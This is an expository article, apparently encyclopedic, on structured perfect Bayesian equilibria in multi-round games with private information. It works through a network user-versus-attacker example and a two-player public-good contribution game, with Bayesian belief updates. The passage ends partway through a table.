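# Structured perfect Bayesian equilibria when players privately observe a hidden state

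## Hidden states, private signals and growing histories

A structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people choose. A solution concept defines precisely what it means for the players' behaviour to fit together. This one applies to games that run over several rounds and in which the players know different things. A player in such a game could base each choice on everything she has seen so far. In a structured equilibrium, she uses a summary that does not grow from round to round, and she would gain nothing by using the full record instead.

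Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, named these equilibria and gave a method for finding them when private information is independent across players. The problem is harder when every player privately observes the same unknown fact. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2025) study that case and introduce the basic model in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*.

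### The game

The hidden state V is the unknown fact. It is drawn once, before play begins, from probabilities that every player knows. In each of T rounds, every player first receives a private signal, a noisy observation of V that nobody else sees. The players then act simultaneously, and everyone sees the actions. Rewards depend on V and on all the players' actions. The players learn their rewards only after the last round, since seeing a reward earlier would give them another clue to V.

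One example in Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos is a computer network that may or may not be secure. An honest user and an attacker both probe it, and in each round each player either sends a request (an attack, in the attacker's case) or stays idle. A probe gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1 for a player who sends a request and 0.4 for one who stays idle, so sending a request also gives a player more accurate information.

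Signals in this game are dependent because they all concern V. A user whose probe came back "secure" has some reason to think that the attacker's did too. But given V and the past actions, one player's signals provide no further information about another's. Most of the positive results for such games rely on this property, called conditional independence.

In round t, a player knows her own t signals and the public history, which here consists of all players' actions in the t − 1 earlier rounds. Game theorists call this her information set because it groups together all the courses of play she cannot tell apart. A strategy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every information set she could face.

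To choose well, she needs probabilities for V, which she computes from her signals and the public history using Bayes' rule. These probabilities are her private belief. Suppose a user starts with a probability of 0.5 that the network is secure, sends a request and gets the signal "secure". She multiplies the initial probability of each state by the probability of getting that signal in that state, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a secure network and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for an insecure one. Her new probability that the network is secure is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If she had stayed idle, the same signal would have raised it only to 0.6.

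### Optimal strategies and consistent beliefs

A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her expected reward by switching to another strategy while the rest keep theirs. This condition is too weak for games played over time. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) point out in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* that it tests for profitable switches only at the start of the game, so it allows threats that nobody would carry out. For example, suppose a shopkeeper threatens a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door. If the rival believes the threat and stays away, the shopkeeper never has to act on it, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the rival did open, the shopkeeper would do better to share the customers than to start the price war.

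Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) rules out such cases. It consists of a strategy for each player and a system of beliefs, which gives the player's probabilities at each information set for everything she has not seen. The strategies and beliefs must together meet two requirements.

- Sequential rationality: at every information set, including those that the strategies would never lead to, the player's strategy from there on gives her at least as high an expected total reward, from that round to the last, as any other strategy would. The calculation uses her beliefs at that point and takes the others' strategies as given.
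- Consistency: the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. After an action to which the strategies gave probability zero it would divide zero by zero, and theorists differ on what to demand there.

Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information*, describe the difference from Nash equilibrium, whose version for players with private information requires the first inequality to hold only in round 1.

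Every finite game of this kind has at least one PBE under the economist Giacomo Bonanno's definition, which Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) use in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. The network game has two states, two signals and two actions, so it is finite, and has a PBE, if the number of rounds is fixed. It remains open how to find an equilibrium, and whether there is one in which players can rely on summaries instead of full histories.

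### Why working backwards fails

The standard tool for games over time is backward induction, which solves the last round first, uses that solution to solve the round before it, and so on back to the start. This works well when everybody sees the state, because each point of the game then opens a smaller game that can be solved on its own. *Equilibria for games with asymmetric information* (Anastasopoulos, 2016), a set of lecture slides, shows for a simple example that the equilibrium strategies need to depend only on the current state and can ignore the record of past actions.

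The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole built this into a solution concept, Markov perfect equilibrium, in which players respond only to the part of the past that still matters for payoffs. Economists have used it, for instance, to model firms that enter an industry, invest and leave. It replaces a long history with a short summary, as a structured equilibrium is meant to do, but it assumes that all players observe the same state.

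When players have different information, the equilibrium has to account for their beliefs. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026) studies two opponents who each choose when to stop. If they have symmetric information, a Markov perfect equilibrium is enough. If only one player is informed, the state must also include the uninformed player's belief. The paper constructs its own version of PBE for this case because no existing definition was known to fit.

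Backward induction fails because beliefs depend on strategies. Suppose the user in the earlier example puts probability 0.9 on "secure", and the attacker has had a single signal, also wrong with probability 0.1. The user now sees an attack. With the same signals of her own and the same observed action, her new belief depends on which strategy she thinks the attacker is using. If she thinks the attacker attacks only on the signal "not secure", then an attack has probability 0.1 on a secure network and 0.9 on an insecure one, and her belief falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If she thinks the attacker attacks whatever the signal, she learns nothing from the attack and her belief stays at 0.9.

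Suppose the user benefits from using the network only if her belief is above 0.7. An attack then drives her away under the first strategy but not under the second. This matters to the attacker, who gains from an attack in this game only if the network is insecure and the honest user is active. An attacker with the signal "not secure" may therefore prefer to wait a round. But if attackers with that signal wait, the user was wrong to interpret an attack as she did.

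The best action in round 2 depends on a belief, which depends on the strategy in round 1, and the best strategy in round 1 depends on what happens in round 2. Someone who starts from the last round therefore does not know what beliefs players will hold there. Vasal and colleagues describe the search for a PBE as a fixed-point problem over all strategies and beliefs for the whole game, and they know of no general method for splitting it into rounds.

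Signalling is the influence of an action on what others infer about the actor's private information, and it makes beliefs and strategies depend on each other. Ouyang and colleagues single out games without signalling. If a player's private information no longer matters once the round is over, for example because it is drawn afresh each round, nobody needs to infer it from her past actions. One can then work out the beliefs first and solve for the strategies by ordinary backward induction. This doesn't work when the hidden state stays fixed for the whole game, because what the attacker knows about the network in one round will still matter to the user in the next.

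### How fast histories grow

Tavafoghi and colleagues name a second obstacle alongside the circle. Players' information accumulates, and the strategies have to cover all of it.

In the network game, the number of information sets grows quickly. By round t, a player has seen one of 2^t possible sequences of signals. Each earlier round ended in one of four pairs of actions, so there are 4^(t−1) public histories. Her strategy therefore needs an entry for each of 2^t × 4^(t−1) = 2^(3t−2) information sets in that round. That is 2 in round 1, 16 in round 2, 128 in round 3, 8,192 in round 5 and 268,435,456 in round 10.

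The number of strategies is far larger. A game of only three rounds has 2 + 16 + 128 = 146 information sets per player, with two actions at each, so each player has 2^146 strategies, or roughly 9 followed by 43 zeros, even if players never randomize. No practical algorithm lists them all. Konicki and colleagues' algorithm gradually improves the strategies at each information set, and they prove that it converges for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But the number of information sets still grows eightfold with every round.

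Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos call a PBE structured if its strategies depend on a player's history only through a summary whose set of possible values is the same in every round, even as the history grows. This restriction applies only to the equilibrium strategies. A player can deviate to a strategy that uses her entire history, and in equilibrium no such deviation can be profitable.

Suppose a person acting alone has received ten equally reliable signals. Their order doesn't matter, so the 1,024 possible sequences reduce to eleven cases, according to how many signals were "secure", and each case gives one probability for V. It is well known that this probability is all she needs from the past, whatever she does next. One might hope that players in a game could also keep only their private beliefs.

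### Beliefs about beliefs

If the attacker acts on a private belief about V, the user has to estimate that belief to predict what the attacker will do. Her estimate depends on her own signals because the players' signals are dependent. The more secure the network looks to her, the more secure she expects it to look to the attacker. Her belief about the attacker's belief is therefore also private, and it affects what she does. The attacker must then form a belief about her belief, and the user must form a belief about that one. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos observe that this chain continues as long as each new layer of beliefs is private. It stops if at some step the new beliefs are public or are publicly known functions of the earlier beliefs.

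This regress appears when players discard their histories. It does not arise in a PBE in full histories, where each player holds probabilities for V and for the signals that the others have received. Since the strategies link signals to actions, these probabilities are enough to predict what the others will do. A player who keeps only a probability for V may have discarded information she needs to estimate the others' beliefs. If she stores that estimate as well, the others have one more thing to estimate, so the summary may keep growing, layer by layer, as the history does with each round.

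Economists had already met the same chain in an older setting. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered players who do not know one another's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what she expects player 2's payoffs to be (a first-order expectation), on what she thinks player 2 expects hers to be (second-order), and so on without end. With n players, each must form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. Harsanyi thought this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

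He solved this by combining everything private about a player, both her payoffs and her information, into a single object called her type. Chance draws all the types at the start from a joint distribution that every player knows, and each player sees only her own. Given her type, she can work out probabilities for the other players' types. Each of those types has its own probabilities in turn, so the joint distribution determines beliefs of every order without anyone having to write them down.

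*Epistemic Game Theory* (Siniscalchi 2007) gives an example with two players, each of two possible types and each unsure whether some fact about the other is a or b. Player 1's first type is certain that the fact about player 2 is a and that player 2 is also of the first type. That type of player 2 puts probability 0.5 on the fact about player 1 being b and player 1 being of the first type, and 0.5 on the fact being a and player 1 being of the second type. Player 1's second type puts probability 0.7 on b. So player 1's first type is certain that player 2 gives probability 0.5 to player 1's believing b with probability 0.7. This is a third-order belief, and beliefs of any order can be worked out from the same four-row table.

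Harsanyi's device resolves the regress in principle, but it does not guarantee a small set of types. The table has four rows because Siniscalchi chose an example with four types. In the network game, a player's private information in round t is her whole sequence of signals, so treating it as her type gives 2^t types. One could instead identify a type with the beliefs themselves. This gives the universal type space, which Siniscalchi describes and which contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. Each type in it is an infinite list of first-order beliefs, second-order beliefs and so on.

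A type can therefore carry the whole hierarchy of beliefs, but Harsanyi's construction does not guarantee that a fixed number of quantities can summarize it in every round. That requires some special feature of the information. The simplest is independence, where a player's private information has no bearing on anyone else's. Her own signals then do not affect her beliefs about the others, and everyone who has seen the same actions can hold the same belief about what a given player knows. Because that belief is public, players do not have to form private beliefs about one another's beliefs.

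## A public-good game with independent private costs

Vasal and colleagues illustrate their method with a game that has this independence. Two players, here called Ann and Bob, would both benefit from a shared good, such as a cleared path. In each round they decide simultaneously whether to contribute. A player whose cost of contributing is x gets 1 − x for contributing, 1 if only the other player contributes, and 0 if neither does.

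Each player's cost is either low (0.2) or high (1.2) and stays the same for the whole game. Chance draws the two costs independently, each high with probability 0.1, and each player sees only their own. The game lasts two rounds, and both players see the first round's actions before the second. The game is adapted from an example in the textbook *Game Theory* by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole.

In this game, the only thing each player doesn't know is the other's cost, and nobody receives signals about a common hidden state. In the last round, a high-cost player never contributes, since it would cost 1.2 to gain at most 1. A low-cost player would rather contribute than have nobody do it, but would most like the other player to do it. This gives low-cost players a reason to look like high-cost ones in round 1, because if Bob expects no help from Ann, he is more likely to contribute himself.

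### Prescriptions

Ann's action in round 2 can depend on her cost and on what happened in round 1. Anastasopoulos describes two equivalent ways to think of such a strategy. The first is a single function from her cost and the public history to an action or a lottery over actions. In the second, the public history selects a rule, called a prescription, such as "contribute if your cost is low, otherwise don't", and Ann applies it to her own cost. Bob can work out the prescription too, because it depends only on public information, but he can't tell which action it will produce. In this game a prescription consists of two numbers, the probability of contributing when the cost is low and the probability when it is high.

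Prescriptions come from the study of teams, whose members know different things but want the same outcome. In the common-information approach of *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), an imagined coordinator sees only what all the members know and gives each member a prescription. In the paper's small example, two members each see one shared and one private observation, and all observations and actions have two possible values. A member's strategy must give an action for each of four combinations of observations, so each member has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat each value of the shared observation separately, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total. Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker, the standard methods for individual decisions under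 uncertainty also apply.

Ann and Bob want different things, so no coordinator can choose for both of them. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) adapted the approach to games by giving each player a virtual counterpart, who sees the common information and chooses that player's prescriptions. The paper assumed that the public belief does not depend on the players' strategies, which rules out signalling. That assumption fails in the public-good game, where an action can reveal a player's cost.

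### The public belief

The public belief consists of two probabilities, πA that Ann's cost is high and πB that Bob's is. Both players start from (0.1, 0.1) and apply Bayes' rule after each round. If πᵢ(x) is the public probability that player i has cost x, and γᵢ(aᵢ | x) is the probability that her prescription gives action aᵢ at that cost, the new probability is

πᵢ′(x) = πᵢ(x) γᵢ(aᵢ | x) / Σ πᵢ(y) γᵢ(aᵢ | y),

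where the sum runs over both possible costs y. Suppose Bob's prescription is to contribute only if his cost is low. Then πB falls to 0 if he contributes and rises to 1 if he doesn't. If a low-cost Bob contributes only half the time and a high-cost Bob never does, inaction is weaker evidence, and πB rises only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18.

The denominator is zero if a player takes an action that her prescription rules out at every cost that has positive probability under the public belief. Vasal and colleagues then leave the belief about her unchanged. Their general model also lets private information change from round to round, provided that each player's information changes independently of the others' given the actions. This adds a factor to the formula.

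The rule treats Ann and Bob separately, and independence is what justifies this. Write Q(x) for the initial probability of cost x. After one round, the probability of any combination of costs and actions is

[Q(xA) γA(aA | xA)] × [Q(xB) γB(aB | xB)].

The first bracket contains only Ann's cost and action, and the second only Bob's. Dividing by the total probability of the observed actions, as Bayes' rule requires, leaves a product of one term for Ann and one for Bob. Later rounds multiply each bracket by more terms of the same kind, so the two costs remain independent given the public history in every round.

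Ann's own cost therefore gives her no information about Bob's. Whether her cost is low or high, her belief about him is πB, which Bob can calculate too. She can also calculate his belief about her, which is πA. That belief may be badly wrong, and she will know if it is, but she doesn't have to guess it, so they don't need to track further beliefs about beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues prove that the same holds if Ann secretly abandons her strategy, since her belief about Bob depends on his strategy and the public history, not on her own strategy.

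### Solving backwards for every belief

Backward induction starts from the last round, where the beliefs are not yet known, so Vasal and colleagues solve that round for every public belief that could arise.

A low-cost Ann gets 0.8 in round 2 if she contributes. If she doesn't, she gets 1 when Bob contributes, so her expected payoff is (1 − πB) times the probability that a low-cost Bob contributes. She compares this payoff with 0.8, and Bob does the same calculation about her. The table shows one set of solutions. It omits high-cost players because they never contribute.

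| Public belief | Low-cost Ann contributes with probability | Low-cost Bob contributes with probability |
|---|---|---|
| πA and πB both below 0.2 | 0.8 / (1 − πA) | 0.8 / (1 − πB) |
| πA below 0.2, πB above | 1 | 0 |
| πA above 0.2, πB below | 0 | 1 |
| πA and πB both above 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

When both probabilities are below 0.2, there are two other solutions, in which only Ann or only Bob contributes. The problem in round 1 depends on which solution is chosen for round 2.

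The table also determines Wᵢ(π, x), the expected round-2 reward of player i with cost x when the public belief is π. At π = (0.1, 1), for instance, a low-cost Bob leaves the work to Ann and gets 0.9, the probability that her cost is low. At π = (0.1, 0), he gets 0.8.

One can now go back a round. For every public belief π, the method looks for prescriptions γ* such that, for each player i and each cost x,

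γᵢ*(· | x) maximises E[ Rᵢ(x, a) + Wᵢ(F(π, γ*, a), x) ].

Here Rᵢ is the reward in this round, a is the pair of actions and F is the Bayes update from above. In the expectation, the other player's cost is drawn from the public belief and her action is given by γ*, while player i's own action comes from whatever alternative she is considering. This is a fixed-point equation because γ* appears on both sides. The prescriptions must be optimal when everybody interprets actions by assuming that the players follow those prescriptions. In a longer game, the solution gives a new W, and we repeat the same step for the previous round.

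F must contain γ*, not the alternative that the player is considering. Suppose Ann expects a low-cost Bob to contribute in round 1, but he secretly decides not to. She sees only that he did nothing, so she concludes that his cost is high. The belief moves to πB = 1, and he gets 0.9 in round 2. If the update used his secret plan instead, his inaction would be uninformative, πB would stay at 0.1, and the value calculated for his second round would be 0.8, which is wrong.

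Anastasopoulos considers several equations that look natural but fail. Adapting the team equation directly makes a prescription optimal on average over a player's possible costs, but a PBE requires it to be optimal for her actual cost. If the equation fixes her cost but uses her whole alternative prescription in the update, the solution can make Ann's action depend on Bob's cost, which she doesn't know. If the update uses only the part of the alternative that applies to her actual cost, she can follow the resulting prescriptions, but the proof that they form an equilibrium no longer works.

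Once the rule for updating the public belief is fixed in the right way, each player faces a one-person decision problem in which only her own cost and the public belief matter. She therefore has a best reply that depends only on these two things, even though she could use her whole history. Vasal and colleagues prove that every solution of the equations yields a PBE and that every structured PBE of this type can be found this way. But the equations may have no solution, and a later counterexample refuted a conjecture by Ouyang and colleagues that such equilibria always exist.

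### Running forwards

The backward pass produces a table of prescriptions for every belief. The forward pass starts from the actual initial belief, here (0.1, 0.1), and looks up the prescriptions for round 1. After the players act, it updates the belief and looks up the prescriptions for round 2.

For round 1, Vasal and colleagues find a solution in which Ann never contributes and Bob contributes only if his cost is low. If Bob contributes, the belief becomes (0.1, 0), and in round 2 a low-cost Ann contributes with probability 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 and Bob with probability 0.8. If Bob doesn't contribute in round 1, the belief becomes (0.1, 1), and in round 2 only a low-cost Ann contributes. Readers can check the solution by adding the expected rewards from both rounds.

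| Player | Contributes in round 1 | Doesn't contribute in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost Ann | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| High-cost Ann | −0.2 + 0.72 = 0.52 | 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62 |
| Low-cost Bob | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| High-cost Bob | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

Only a low-cost Bob does better by contributing, as the solution requires. By not contributing, he would pass for a high-cost player and gain 0.1 in round 2, but he would lose 0.8 in round 1 because Ann isn't going to contribute. Bob's action reveals his cost completely, and Ann's reveals nothing about hers. There is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed.

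This equilibrium depends on what the players would conclude if Ann contributed in round 1, which she never does in equilibrium. Under the rule above, πA would stay at 0.1. Suppose instead that Bob took the contribution as proof that Ann's cost is high, a strange inference but one that Bayes' rule allows. A low-cost Ann could then contribute in round 1, let Bob contribute in round 2 if his cost is low, and expect 0.8 + 0.98 = 1.78 in total. This is more than 1.7, so the strategies would no longer form an equilibrium. Vasal and colleagues note that other rules for such events, including refinements like the intuitive criterion, generate different sets of equilibria.

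In a third equilibrium, Ann and Bob behave alike. In round 1, each contributes with probability 0.74 if their own cost is low and never if it is high. A contribution therefore proves that the cost is low. After no contribution, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a high cost to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.26) = 0.3. (The formula in the paper gives 0.13, which must be a slip, since a low-cost player would then always prefer to contribute.) At 0.3, a low-cost player expects a payoff of 1.6 from either choice and is willing to randomize. If the game had only one round, the same player would contribute with probability 0.89. Signalling explains the difference, because a low-cost player who doesn't contribute in round 1 looks more like a high-cost one and may get a free ride in round 2.

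So a single table for round 2 leads to at least three equilibria, and the method does not choose between them.

### The parallel method of Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis

According to *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018), two groups of researchers independently found this way of splitting the problem into rounds. Ouyang and colleagues call their version common information based perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They treat each round as a small game in which the players' private information is drawn from the public belief and the payoffs include the value of future rounds. They fix a rule for updating the public belief, find an equilibrium of the small game, and require the update rule to be consistent with that equilibrium under Bayes' rule. Together, the equilibrium and consistency conditions restate the fixed-point equation.

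The strategies also use a second public belief, calculated as if players had chosen their past actions without regard to private information. It limits what players may believe after an event of probability zero to beliefs that give no weight to what could not have happened under any strategy, and any such belief is allowed. In the public-good game, this second belief would stay at (0.1, 0.1) throughout.

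Ouyang and colleagues apply the method to two senders who share a communication channel. Each can store one packet, and only that sender knows whether a packet is waiting. A new packet arrives in each round with probability 0.5. If exactly one sender transmits, the packet gets through and both earn 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and remain stored. A packet that arrives when the store is full is lost, and that sender's payoff falls by 2.

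Here the private information changes over time, and the actions affect how it changes. After a collision, everybody knows that both stores are full, and each sender transmits with probability 2/3 in the second and last round. After a successful transmission, the sender's store is empty until a new packet arrives, so the public probability that it is full becomes 0.5. If a sender with a packet was certain to transmit, silence shows that the store was empty, and the probability is again 0.5. The beliefs remain public because arrivals at one store are independent of arrivals at the other.

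### An infinite horizon

A game without a last round has no place to start the backward pass. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, replace it with one equation that has to hold in every round. A reward that comes n rounds later counts δⁿ times as much as one now, where the discount factor δ is below 1. The unknowns are the prescriptions and the values W together:

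γᵢ*(· | x) maximises E[ Rᵢ(x, a) + δ Wᵢ(F(π, γ*, a), x) ], and Wᵢ(π, x) is the value of this maximum.

The same W now appears for this round and the next. The rule that turns beliefs into prescriptions is also the same in every round, though the players' behaviour still changes with the public belief.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove that any solution with bounded values gives a PBE. The usual proofs for one-person problems don't work here, because γ* appears inside the update and the equation is not a plain maximization. They therefore stop the game after T rounds and give each player W as a final reward, so that the finite-horizon result applies. As T grows, discounting makes this reward negligible, so the result also holds for the infinite game. They leave open whether the equation has a solution.

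They solve the public-good game numerically for δ = 0, 0.5 and 0.95. At δ = 0 only the present counts, and the players behave as in the last round of the short game. As δ rises, low-cost players choose not to contribute at more beliefs, to seem high-cost. More surprisingly, high-cost players contribute at some beliefs. A player whom the others consider low-cost, and whose partner probably has a high cost, may accept a loss of 0.2 now because a later free ride is worth 1.

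In simulations at δ = 0.95, the players learn each other's costs almost perfectly within a few rounds from nearly every initial belief. A low-cost player's average reward per round is between 0.865 and 0.894, depending on the initial belief. Two low-cost players would get 0.9 each by taking equal turns, and at most 0.81 each by randomizing independently with the same probability. High-cost players get between 0.3 and 0.395 in equilibrium, compared with 0.4 from taking turns and 0.16 from randomizing. The equilibrium is close to full coordination for the one pair of costs simulated, but the theory does not guarantee this in other cases.

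### Payoffs and incentives

Players seem to lose nothing by ignoring most of the history. Vasal and colleagues prove that, for any strategies, however complicated, they can construct structured ones that give every combination of private information and actions the same probability in each round as the original strategies do. Each player's expected reward is therefore also unchanged. To construct these strategies, they first discard each player's outdated private information. They then take all the public histories that lead to the same public belief and mix the prescriptions that the original strategies would have used after them, in proportion to how likely each history was.

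The proof draws all players' prescriptions jointly, so the players may need a lottery whose outcome everyone can see. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin in round 1 to decide whether to contribute, whatever their costs. Their actions reveal nothing about those costs, and the public belief stays at (0.1, 0.1). In round 2 Ann contributes if their first actions matched, and Bob contributes if they differed. Exactly one of them contributes, and each is equally likely to do so. They can't achieve this if they know only the public belief and randomize separately, because the belief is the same whether their first actions matched or differed.

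Even with such a lottery, the result shows only that structured strategies can reproduce the original payoffs. They may not form an equilibrium, even if the original strategies do. Each player's structured strategy is built from everyone's original strategies, so when Ann alone changes her original strategy, Bob's structured strategy generally changes too. The original equilibrium guarantees that Ann can't gain by changing her strategy while Bob keeps his original one, but she might still gain by changing her structured strategy while Bob keeps his structured one.

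The repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Ouyang and colleagues use to show that past actions can help players coordinate, illustrates the gap. In each round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the game never ends and the players are patient enough, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever once anyone defects. Nobody has private information, so the public belief never changes, and a structured strategy of the kind Sinha and Anastasopoulos use must do the same thing in every round. "Always cooperate" is such a strategy, and it gives exactly the same payoffs as cooperation sustained by the threat. But it isn't an equilibrium, because a player who defects gains immediately and isn't punished later. The only structured equilibrium is to defect in every round.

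In that game, the restriction to structured equilibria lowers payoffs. Vasal and colleagues don't claim that structured equilibria are better or worse in general than equilibria in unrestricted strategies, and they leave the relation between the two sets open. The best structured equilibrium can't be better than the best PBE, since it is a PBE, but an unrestricted equilibrium chosen at random could be better or worse. Vasal and colleagues favour structured equilibria because they are simpler to find and to play, which is also why economists favour Markov perfect equilibria when everyone has the same information.

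## Two users of a network: what each believes about the other's beliefs

In the public-good game, Ann learned nothing about Bob's cost from her own, so a single public belief about Bob was right for everybody. In the network game, a user's own signal affects what she expects the attacker to have seen, so no single distribution of the attacker's belief is right both when her probe came back "secure" and when it came back "not secure".

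But given the hidden state, the user's own result doesn't change the user's belief about the attacker's result. If the network is secure and probes err with probability 0.1, the attacker's probe came back "secure" with probability 0.9. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos therefore define the public belief separately for each hidden state, and prove that this stops the chain of beliefs about beliefs.

### Payoffs and timing

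A player who stays idle earns nothing in that round. A request or an attack costs c, and the rest of the reward depends on the network's state and the other player.

| | Network secure | Not secure, other player active | Not secure, other player idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who sends a request | r₁ − c | −r₂ − c | −c |
| Attacker who attacks | −r₁ − c | r₂ − c | −c |

The error rates of 0.1 after a request or an attack and 0.4 after idling apply to the signal at the start of the next round. No action comes before the first signal, so the calculations below assume that it is wrong with probability 0.1 for both players. They also assume that both players initially believe the network is secure with probability 0.5.

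### A belief for each state

The user privately assigns probability ξU(v) to state v, and the attacker assigns it ξA(v). Since there are only two states, one number is enough to specify a belief, and "a belief of 0.9" means a probability of 0.9 that the network is secure.

The public belief has one part for each player. πA(ξ | v) is the probability that the attacker's private belief equals ξ, given the state v and the public history, and πU(ξ | v) is the same probability for the user. Anyone who has seen the actions and knows the strategies can calculate both parts. In round 1, each player has had one signal, so her belief is either 0.9 or 0.1. It is 0.9 with probability 0.9 on a secure network and with probability 0.1 on an insecure one.

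The public belief describes what a player would believe if the network were secure and what she would believe if it weren't. It contains no probability for the state itself. Each player's view on whether the network is secure is part of her private belief.

A structured strategy depends only on the public belief and the player's private belief. As in the public-good game, the public belief determines a prescription, which the player applies to her private information, here her private belief. The attacker's prescription γA gives the probability γA(a | ξ) that an attacker with private belief ξ takes action a.

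### Why signals stay independent given the state

The errors in the two players' probes are independent by assumption. It is less obvious that their signals remain independent once everyone has seen several rounds of actions, because the players react to each other. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies people who repeatedly get private signals about a fixed state and watch one another's choices. Those choices are correlated even given the state, so if one person picks the action that suits a low state, the others become more likely to pick it too.

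The proof for the network game writes out the probability of everything that has happened. Let x₁ and x₂ be the user's first two signals, y₁ and y₂ the attacker's, and a the pair of actions in round 1, made up of aU and aA. Q is the probability of a signal, and gU and gA are the players' strategies, which may be of any kind. For a given state v,

P(x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, a | v) = [Q(x₁ | v) gU(aU | x₁) Q(x₂ | v, a)] × [Q(y₁ | v) gA(aA | y₁) Q(y₂ | v, a)].

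The user's signals occur only in the first bracket and the attacker's only in the second. To get the probability of the signals given the actions, we divide by P(a | v), the sum of this expression over all possible signals. That sum is also a product, of the first bracket summed over x₁ and x₂ and the second summed over y₁ and y₂. So

P(x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ | v, a) = P(x₁, x₂ | v, a) × P(y₁, y₂ | v, a).

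Each further round multiplies each player's bracket by the probability of her action given her own signals and the past actions, and by the probability of her next signal. The past actions appear in both brackets, but everybody has seen them, so they are fixed here and don't make either bracket depend on the other player's signals. The same argument works for any number of players. A player's private belief depends only on her own signals and the public history, so private beliefs are also independent given the state.

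The strategies affect how likely each signal is after a given action, but they can't make the signals dependent as long as the players randomise separately and everyone sees each action by itself. To see why the second condition matters, suppose the user sends a request only on the signal "secure", the attacker attacks only on "not secure", and an outsider learns only that exactly one of them was active. The outsider can conclude that the two signals were the same, so for him they are perfectly correlated even if he knows the state.

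We also have to fix the state v. If we average over v, the probability becomes a sum of two products, which in general isn't a single product. In round 1, for example, both signals are "secure" with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, while independence would give 0.25.

Harel and colleagues use this kind of independence to calculate how often a whole group makes the same mistake for many periods. They prove that everyone has chosen the low action so far exactly when each person's own evidence has stayed below a certain threshold in every period. Given the state, whether one person's evidence has stayed below the threshold is independent of whether anyone else's has, even though people's choices depend on one another.

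### Updating the private belief

After round 1, the user has two new pieces of evidence, the attacker's action and her own next signal. To interpret the action, she needs its probability in each state:

αA(v) = Σ πA(ξ | v) γA(aA | ξ),

where the sum runs over the attacker's possible beliefs ξ. Her own past signals don't appear in this formula, because they tell her nothing about the attacker's belief once v is given. Bayes' rule then gives her new belief after a signal x:

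ξU′(v) = ξU(v) αA(v) Q(x | v, a) / Σ ξU(w) αA(w) Q(x | w, a),

with the sum over both states w. If there are more players, each of the others contributes a factor like αA(v). The user's own prescription is absent as well. She already knows her signals, so she learns nothing from her own choice of action.

Suppose the prescriptions in round 1 are as follows. The user sends a request if her belief is 0.9 and stays idle if it is 0.1. An attacker with a belief of 0.1 attacks with probability 0.5, and one with a belief of 0.9 never attacks. (Whether players want to follow these prescriptions depends on r₁, r₂, c and what happens later.) Suppose also that the user gets the signal "secure" and sends a request, and the attacker stays idle.

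On a secure network, the attacker stays idle with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. On an insecure one, the probability is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the user's second signal is also "secure", her new belief is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.993.

If it is "not secure", the same formula gives 0.633.

If she had stayed idle in round 1 instead, the second signal would have moved her belief only to 0.959 or 0.912. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos point out that this difference can give a player a reason not to be idle all the time.

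### Updating the public belief

The attacker's private belief has changed too, and the user can't see how. The public belief has to follow it through every case that fits the observed actions. For each state v,

πA′(ξ′ | v) = Σ πA(ξ | v) γA(aA | ξ) Q(y | v, a) / αA(v).

The sum runs over every pair of old belief ξ and new signal y that would lead the attacker to the new belief ξ′. The first two factors, divided by αA(v), give the probability that the attacker held the old belief, conditional on the action that everyone saw. The factor Q gives the probability of the new signal. If αA(v) is zero, Bayes' rule doesn't apply and the model needs a separate rule.

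In the example, the attacker stayed idle, so the next signal is wrong with probability 0.4. The attacker has also seen the user send a request, which a user does only after the signal "secure". That signal is nine times as likely on a secure network as on an insecure one, so the request multiplies the attacker's odds that the network is secure by 9. This leads to four possible beliefs.

| Attacker's old belief | New signal | New belief | Probability if secure | Probability if not secure |
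|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | "secure" | 0.992 | 0.568 | 0.073 |
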